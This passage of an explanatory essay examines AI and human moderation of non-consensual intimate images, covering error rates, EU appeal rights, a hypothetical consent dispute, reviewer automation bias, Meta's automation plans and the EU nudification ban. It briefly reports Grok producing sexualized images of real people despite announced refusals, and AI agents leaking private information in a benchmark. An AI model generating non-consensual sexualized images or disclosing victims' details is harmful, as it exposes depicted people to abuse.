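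A lower error rate can produce more mistakes if the number of decisions grows. If staff made a million decisions with a 5% error rate, they would make 50,000 mistakes. If cheaper AI tools made ten million decisions with a 4.35% error rate, they would make 435,000. This could still be an improvement, because some of those decisions would catch abuse that nobody had looked at before. But the lower error rate would not help people who were wrongly banned, and the queue of appeals could grow several times longer.

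To count mistakes, Meta also needs a correct answer to compare each decision with. Companies normally use their expert reviewers' judgment of what the policy requires. That works well for deciding whether a picture shows nudity, but a decision that follows the policy can still be wrong about whether the person consented. Meta's specialists found no violation in the Instagram video of the woman in the form-fitting dress, whose friend said it had been made without her consent. A tool that also found no violation would have been counted as correct.

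The claim is evidence that the tools apply Meta's rules somewhat more accurately than its staff on the cases Meta compared, but it doesn't show how often the tools or the staff detect missing consent, or how well Meta corrects its errors on appeal. To test appeals, independent reviewers could contact the people involved in a random sample of bans, including bans that nobody appealed.

### The right to complain in the EU

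The EU's Digital Services Act gives both the poster and the person depicted much more opportunity to contest a platform's decision than American law does. A platform that removes a picture or suspends an account must give the poster a statement of reasons, which includes the facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. The poster has at least six months to complain through a free internal system. Anyone who reported a picture that the platform left up, including the person depicted, can complain in the same way.

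Software is allowed to make the first decision alone, but if someone complains, the platform has to decide the complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A model could presumably still summarize the case and recommend an outcome. The platform would hardly be serving the rule's purpose, even if it complied formally, if an employee approved hundreds of recommendations an hour without reading them.

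A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays most of the fees. The body should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 for very complex disputes. Platforms must take part in good faith, but the decision does not bind them. Ninety days is far too slow for a woman who wants a picture taken down, though it may be tolerable for a poster who wants an account back. In cases of suspected CSAM, the body may be unable to receive the picture lawfully and may have to rely on the platform's description.

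The law also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing reports or complaints from anyone who frequently files obviously unfounded ones. The American Act has no such rule. But small companies are exempt from most of these duties, and offshore sites may ignore them.

In early 2026, the European Commission reported that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the law took effect, and that platforms had reversed almost 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. These figures cover all kinds of content, including spam and hate speech, and neither is an error rate for intimate images.

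Reversal rates depend heavily on who appeals. Imagine 10,000 removals of which 500 are wrong, and an appeals process that never makes a mistake:

| Share of wrongly treated posters who appeal | Share of others who appeal | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 675 | 200 | 30% |
| 10% | 5% | 525 | 50 | 10% |

The true error rate is 5% in both rows. In the second row, the reversal rate is lower only because fewer of the wrongly treated people appealed. The platform would look more accurate in that row, but it would leave 450 mistakes uncorrected instead of 300.

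Cases that reach outside bodies go through even more selection. The user must know that the body exists, still care after losing the first complaint, and have a dispute that the body can accept. A ruling for the user also doesn't always mean that the platform's original decision was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, rules for the user by default if the platform fails to supply the disputed material, which is a sensible way to encourage cooperation.

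### One disputed picture

Suppose Leo posts a nude photo of his former girlfriend, Nina. She asks the platform to remove it and signs a statement that she did not consent. The platform hides the picture and tells Leo, who appeals. He says Nina agreed to the post when they were together, and sends a screenshot of a message where she wrote "yes, put it up". Nina replies that she was talking about a different picture, and that she told him in June to delete everything.

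An image classifier would confirm that the photo shows a nude adult, which neither of them disputes. The questions they do need to settle call for different evidence:

| Question | What Nina could show | What Leo could show |
|---|---|---|
| Is she the person in the picture? | A live selfie, or other photos from the same day | Little, since he says it is her |
| Did she agree to the post at the time? | Messages asking him to keep the photo private | The full conversation around her "yes" |
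| Does she agree now? | Her own statement | Nothing, because only she can decide this |
| Did he know that she objected? | Her message from June | Evidence that he posted before June and never saw it |

Screenshots are easy to fake, so the platform should give more weight to messages it can check on its own servers with the submitter's permission. Even a genuine "yes" may be ambiguous or may have followed a threat, so if Nina says that Leo pressured her, his screenshot cannot prove otherwise.

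The burden of proof should depend on what the platform is deciding. To have the picture removed, Nina should have to show that she is probably the person in it and state that she does not consent. She should not have to prove that she never agreed, because nobody has a record of what they did not say. Leo claims he had permission, which is much easier to document than its absence.

The picture should stay down even if he proves that Nina agreed in March, because consent to an intimate picture can be withdrawn and she has now plainly withdrawn hers. Many disputes like this are easier than they look, because the platform doesn't have to work out which former partner is telling the truth.

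The platform does have to work out what happened before it punishes Leo. He did nothing wrong if he posted the picture with Nina's permission and took it down when she objected, but he abused her if he posted it after her message in June. A permanent ban needs much stronger evidence than a removal, and for a ban the burden of proof should be on the platform. If it cannot tell what happened, it can keep the picture down and leave his account alone, perhaps with a warning that another picture of Nina will lead to a ban.

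Meanwhile, the platform should hide the picture from everyone except the reviewers, not just from Nina, and keep a protected copy so that it can reverse the decision. It should block identical uploads, but wait for its decision before sending a hash to a shared list such as StopNCII's. Leo needs to know which picture is in dispute and why, but not Nina's address or the text of her report. He will probably guess who complained, which is a serious danger for some victims. The platform should therefore warn them before it contacts the poster and let them choose the timing where the law allows.

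Suppose instead that Nina had posted the picture herself, and Leo had requested its removal by pretending to be her. The platform would hide it just as quickly, because the request would look the same. When Nina appealed, a live selfie could show within minutes that she was the person in the picture. Her wish to keep it online should then outweigh the original request. If the picture showed no face, she might need to provide the original file or a photo of a matching tattoo.

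In the EU, Nina would have a right to this appeal, and a platform would have to temporarily stop processing Leo's reports if he kept filing false ones. In the US, the platform could choose whether to hear her appeal. Restoring her picture would also be risky for the platform, since the Act protects good-faith removals but not good-faith restorations. If the person who sent the selfie turned out to be an impostor, the platform could be penalized for putting a victim's picture back online.

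## Which decisions can be left to a model

A platform could hand the whole dispute between Nina and Leo to a model, from her removal request to his appeal. The model would answer within seconds, and no employee would have to look at the picture. The main argument against this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an intimate image is non-consensual depends on facts that the model does not have.
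2. A verdict that can seriously harm someone should not become final without the facts it depends on.
3. So a model should not give the final verdict on whether an intimate image is non-consensual.

Identical files can differ in consent, so a model that receives only the file cannot reliably judge consent. This argument is weaker if the platform also supplies messages, signed statements and account histories. It is also irrelevant to many moderation decisions. For example, a model needs no outside facts to apply a ban on all nudity.

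The second premise is too strong, because sometimes nobody can get the facts. Leo may never reply and Nina may have lost her messages, but the platform must still either leave the picture up or take it down. A more defensible version would require the platform to make a reasonable attempt to get the facts, and to impose no penalty that its evidence can't support. The platform could then take the picture down based on Nina's signed statement, but would need more evidence before closing Leo's account.

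### Would a person do any better?

A human moderator who sees only the same picture and caption as the model lacks the same facts, so the argument against letting the model decide applies equally to the moderator. Google's reviewers, for example, looked at Mark's photographs of his son and confirmed the software's mistake. Adding a person to the process addresses this problem only if that person can learn something the model could not.

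While a platform investigates a picture, other people can view and copy it, so leaving it up in the meantime favours the poster. This is a good reason to let a model hide the picture at once, which is acceptable because hiding need not be final. To keep an unreviewed hold from becoming permanent, the platform could set a deadline for a person to decide and publish how often it misses that deadline.

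*Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderating conflicts between people with unequal power, cites earlier research in which human moderators were not always neutral and heavy workloads impaired their judgment. Meta (2026) reports that in early tests its newer AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Solicitation usually appears in the post itself, so the post gives a model most of the information needed to detect it. Fewer mistakes could help people like the transgender and non-binary couple whose fundraising posts Instagram removed under its solicitation rule.

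It is less clear that models are more consistent than people. In the RuleSafe-VL test, models were far less consistent than human experts when one fact in a case changed. A fault in one automated system can also affect many people at once. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

Models can also spare reviewers from looking at harmful material while still leaving the decision to a person. Nina and Leo agree about what the picture shows, so a model could confirm that it is an intimate image, and a reviewer could then decide the dispute from the messages without opening the image.

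### Could a model ask the questions itself?

Defenders of human review can reply that a person can ask questions, be held accountable for a decision and recognize a case the rule's writers did not foresee. A model that talks to the people involved might be able to do some of this too.

Meta already uses an AI support assistant for simpler tasks. The company says the assistant can take reports of impersonation and other problematic content, help users understand why a post was removed, and track what happens next, and that it typically responds in under five seconds. A more advanced system could ask Nina when she withdrew her permission, ask Leo for the conversation around her "yes", and check whether the dates are consistent. It would then have many of the facts that the argument assumes a model lacks.

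Leo can still lie to a model as easily as to a moderator, and neither can tell from a chat whether someone is standing over Nina as she types. The model would also have to keep Nina's statements from Leo. In MPCI-Bench, AI agents often shared information with people who should not have had it, and a leak here could reveal to an abuser where his victim lives.

A person must answer for each decision, but that person may not need to decide every case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for oversight. The system's behaviour must respond to a human's reasons, and it must be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. A moderator who approves hundreds of verdicts an hour hardly meets either condition. A manager who sets the model's instructions, reads a sample of its decisions and can reverse them might meet both. Still, if the platform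 refuses Nina's request, she can reasonably expect to reach someone who can reconsider it.

Cases that the rules did not foresee are harder to leave to a model. Suppose a platform accepts reports of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) only from the depicted person, and a woman asks it to remove intimate pictures of her dead sister. A capable model might well detect that whoever wrote the rule had not considered death, which a tired moderator might miss. But making an exception would affect every later family in the same position. If the platform let the model make such exceptions, the model would be writing part of the rules as well as applying them.

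### Finding facts, applying rules and choosing them

It helps to separate three tasks that a single verdict can combine:

| Task | Example | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | Did Nina withdraw her consent in June? | Look at the message and its date |
| Applying the rule | Does a sheer dress count as "near nude"? | Ask the people who wrote the policy |
| Choosing the rule | Should a picture of a woman without her hijab count as intimate? | No test set can settle it |

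Even when a rule exists, a model's accuracy depends on how people interpret the rule. Meta's estimate of the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the increase to better reviewer training and changes to the review process, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. If so, an unchanged classifier could have scored differently against the new labels. The Delft researchers also disagreed about whether some images were intimate.

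Lawmakers and platforms define intimate images differently. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added the nudification ban to the AI Act, lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae as intimate parts. It does not list a woman's hair or a man's chest. Meta's NCII rule covers more, including lingerie in a private setting. Two people could agree on every fact about a picture of a woman with her hijab removed, including that she never consented, and still disagree about whether it is an intimate image.

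More training data would not settle the disagreement. Suppose 1,000 annotators label the picture and only 50 call it intimate, all from communities where women cover their hair. Training a model on the majority label would make it match 95% of the annotators, but would discard the judgments of the people who best understand how the picture could harm her.

There is no agreed set of answers to moral questions against which to test a model, even if correct answers exist and a sufficiently wise model could find them. People who have to live under a rule should also have a say in choosing it, even if someone else would choose better. Models can still help, for example by finding cases that a draft rule would treat strangely.

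A platform can avoid part of the dispute by letting the depicted person decide what is acceptable. Meta's rule on unwanted manipulated imagery already covers altered pictures that are not sexual, if the person in them reports them. In a case involving a hijab, for example, the moderator then has to establish whether the woman objects to the edit, and doesn't have to decide whether the picture is intimate. If the rule covered unaltered photographs too, a politician could use it to remove any unflattering press picture, so people still have to choose its limits.

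### Defaults, abstention and asking

Once people have chosen a rule, the safest task for a model is often applying a default, such as the Oversight Board's proposed presumption about sexualized AI impersonations. Outsiders can read and criticize a default before it harms anyone. It will still be wrong in some cases, so the people affected need a way to contest it.

Another design lets the model abstain, which means that it decides some cases and passes the others to a person. Whether this helps depends on what the person can find out. With *p*, *C*_FN and *C*_FP as in the threshold formula (the probability of a violation and the costs of a miss and a wrongful removal), the better automatic decision has an expected error cost of:

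*L* = min(*pC*_FN, (1 − *p*)*C*_FP)

If a review costs *R* and removes a share *s* of that expected cost, the platform should pass the case on when *sL* > *R*. Take the earlier invented costs of 100 for a miss and 50 for a wrongful permanent removal, and let a review cost 5:

| Share of the expected error cost that review removes | When to pass the case on |
|---|---|
| 100% | *p* between 5% and 90% |
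| 20% | *p* between 25% and 50% |
| Under 15% | Never |

A reviewer who can question Nina and Leo might belong near the top of the table, but one who sees only the picture and the model's score may belong in the last row, because that review adds expense and delay without enough new information to justify them.

The model must also refer the right cases to human reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At 100,000 cases a day, that difference would mean 9,600 extra reviews daily. The test did not concern images, but it suggests that a platform should measure how well a model chooses which cases to refer, as well as how often it is right.

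A model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain from judging consent. A model may have high confidence that a picture shows a smiling adult, but that doesn't indicate whether she agreed to its publication. The models in RuleSafe-VL were also much worse than experts at identifying when a necessary fact was missing. A platform would do better to decide in advance which cases go to human review, such as those where the two parties give conflicting accounts or the penalty would be a ban.

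Asking the depicted person is the closest one can get to knowing whether she consented, but it can put a heavy burden on her. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, still online, and classed 50 members in all as depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. They object that EU rules rely on victims to find such images and report them. A member of parliament may have staff who can help her search, but most women don't.

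A platform could reduce that burden by contacting the person pictured when it knows who she is, for instance because the poster has tagged her account. She might be distressed to learn of the picture, and a careless message could reveal it to someone who shares her phone. But she could answer with one tap, and a refusal would be sufficient grounds for the platform to remove the picture.

### Warnings on the user's own device

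Phones can use nudity detection without judging consent. Software scores a picture for nudity, blurs it if the score is high enough, and asks the user whether to view or send it. Apple and Google both offer such warnings. The check runs on the device, so the company doesn't need to receive the picture.

This is a sensible use of a classifier because the software only has to detect nudity, which is visible in the image. If it mistakes a beach photo for a nude, the user taps once more to continue. Someone who receives an unwanted picture can decide whether to view it, and that person should be the one to decide. The warning doesn't protect a woman whose ex-partner is about to forward her photo, because he is the one who sees it and he can still tap "send".

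The British government wants to go further for children. In June 2026, then prime minister Keir Starmer gave Apple and Google three months to stop children from sending nude images (South China Morning Post, *UK’s Starmer gives Apple, Google 3 months*, 2026). On 9 September, the government announced legislation to prevent children from taking, sharing or viewing such images (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, 2026). AppleInsider's *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (2026) argues that Apple's tools were already robust and that iOS 27 was extending them.

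Blocking nude images is easier to defend for children than for adults, and it could interrupt sextortion before the blackmailer gets a picture. But a mistake matters more when the user can't override it. A 16-year-old might be unable to photograph a rash for a doctor, and an adult whose phone treats her as a child could be stopped from taking lawful pictures. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that child safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn about scanning. The privacy concern would be much greater if the phone reported what it found than if it only blurred or blocked the picture.

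### Does human review correct errors or confirm them?

Many of these designs rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes recording what reviewers do instead of assuming that their presence makes a system safe. It distinguishes four outcomes, which would look like this in image moderation:

| Outcome | Example |
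|---|---|
| The reviewer corrects an error | Restores a breast cancer photo that the model removed |
| The reviewer accepts an error | Confirms the removal of that photo |
| The reviewer changes a correct decision | Restores a picture that an ex-partner posted without consent |
| The reviewer escalates the case | Asks a colleague to contact the people involved |

Experiments on other tasks suggest that people can rely too heavily on a model's score. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) gave people case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts that participants anchored on the score, which did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened racial disparities.

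*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI system. People who were sceptical of AI detected its errors more reliably, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If a moderation tool lets reviewers confirm a removal with one click but requires a written reason to reverse it, they may therefore agree with the model for reasons that have little to do with the image.

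The evidence is less discouraging for experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their work, whereas five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Professional moderators know their rules, but if they have only seconds for each case, they may have the same incentive to rush as the online workers.

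*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested more directly whether people catch false positives, using face recognition software. Untrained reviewers caught about 80% of the false matches that the software made at its strictest setting. Their sensitivity, a measure of how well they could tell false matches from true ones, was about 1, where 0 means guessing. Under the standard formula, those two figures imply that the reviewers also rejected about 44% of the true matches, so they caught many errors partly by being quick to call a match false.

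The study also found that stricter settings left fewer errors for people to catch but made those errors harder to spot. Something similar could happen as moderation models improve. If a model stops wrongly removing obvious holiday photos, the mistakes that reach reviewers will mostly be confusing, and reviewers who almost always see correct decisions may pay less attention.

A platform could measure this by planting cases with known answers among a reviewer's ordinary work. For consent, it could use volunteers' pictures with invented captions and messages. It could also show different reviewers the same dispute with different model scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) takes this approach to college admissions, where there may be no single right answer. If reviewers ban Leo at a score of 0.9 but not at 0.6, with every other fact unchanged, then their decisions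 depend heavily on the score.

### What Meta plans to automate

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely more on AI for enforcement and less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models and that Accenture has supplied some of the human moderators. Meta wants AI to take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content.

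According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people write the policies, and AI leads enforcement only where it has consistently outperformed the existing systems in tests. People also make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts and on whether to inform the police. These are among the most serious decisions for the person who posted the content, and errors in them are hard to undo.

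Meta promises human judgment for "the most complex, high-impact decisions". These may include some refusals of removal requests from the people depicted, but Meta doesn't say so, and it should. If a model wrongly rejects a woman's request, the picture stays online, which may harm her more than a ban would harm the poster. In the EU, a platform can't decide her complaint about such a refusal by automated means alone.

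Outsiders will also find it hard to check how well the plan works. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted in a quarter. If they posted 200 billion, Meta could still have wrongly removed almost 200 million. The figure also compares mistakes with all posts, most of which were never at risk of removal. Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how much violating content remains. If the model that measures violations misses the same kinds of images as the model that enforces the rules, those images will not be counted.

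### Deciding before the image exists

An image generator has to decide before the picture exists, so a wrongful refusal does much less harm. It doesn't delete anybody's photograph, close an account or send a name to the police. If producing a non-consensual image does 100 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a request, the developer should refuse whenever the probability of non-consent is above about 1%. Nearly all the confirmed requests in the Delft study concerned someone other than the user, so a general refusal to sexualize real people is easy to justify.

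Developers and lawmakers have tried different rules, including X's promised refusals, Sora's opt-in for likenesses and the EU's requirement of explicit consent. If each kind of rule worked perfectly, it would treat three requests like this:

| Rule | A woman makes a nude of herself | A stranger makes a nude of her | A stranger puts her in a bikini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all sexualized edits of real people | Refused | Refused | Refused |
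| Require opt-in permission for a likeness | Allowed if the tool permits nudity | Refused | Refused |
| EU ban | Allowed with her explicit consent | Prohibited | Outside the ban |

A system that refuses all sexualized images of real people doesn't need to judge consent, but it still has to recognize real people and sexualized results. Grok kept producing such images after X's announcement, which shows that a strict rule is of little use if the software doesn't enforce it. Opt-in permission gives the system information about consent that it could not infer, provided the permission covers sexual use and the person can revoke it.

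The last column matters because many of January's Grok images showed people in underwear or swimwear. The EU law explicitly excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. A company could therefore comply with the ban and still let users make images of real people in bikinis without their consent, although other laws might apply.

Under the ban, regulators assess systems rather than individual pictures. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make non-consensual intimate material. A provider also breaks it if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. Safeguards can include refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and ways to report abuse. A user breaks the ban only by intentionally using a system to make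 such material, so an accidental result doesn't count.

For systems intended to make intimate images of real people, the law's recitals, which explain its purpose, also call for distribution methods that let the provider reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. An app might compare her face in the uploaded photo with a short video she records, and ask her to approve the particular edit. That would be far better evidence than a tick box where the user promises to have permission, though a partner could still pressure her into making the recording.

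The law also exempts edits, such as brightening a nude photo, that don't increase exposure or change the nature of a sexual act. Scoring the picture before and after the edit, as suggested earlier for Bouchaud and Faddoul's check, would help a filter apply this exemption.

Much now depends on how national authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. Individuals can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that, shortly before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it.

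The maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover is also less daunting for small companies, which face whichever limit is lower, while large ones face whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification app with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000.
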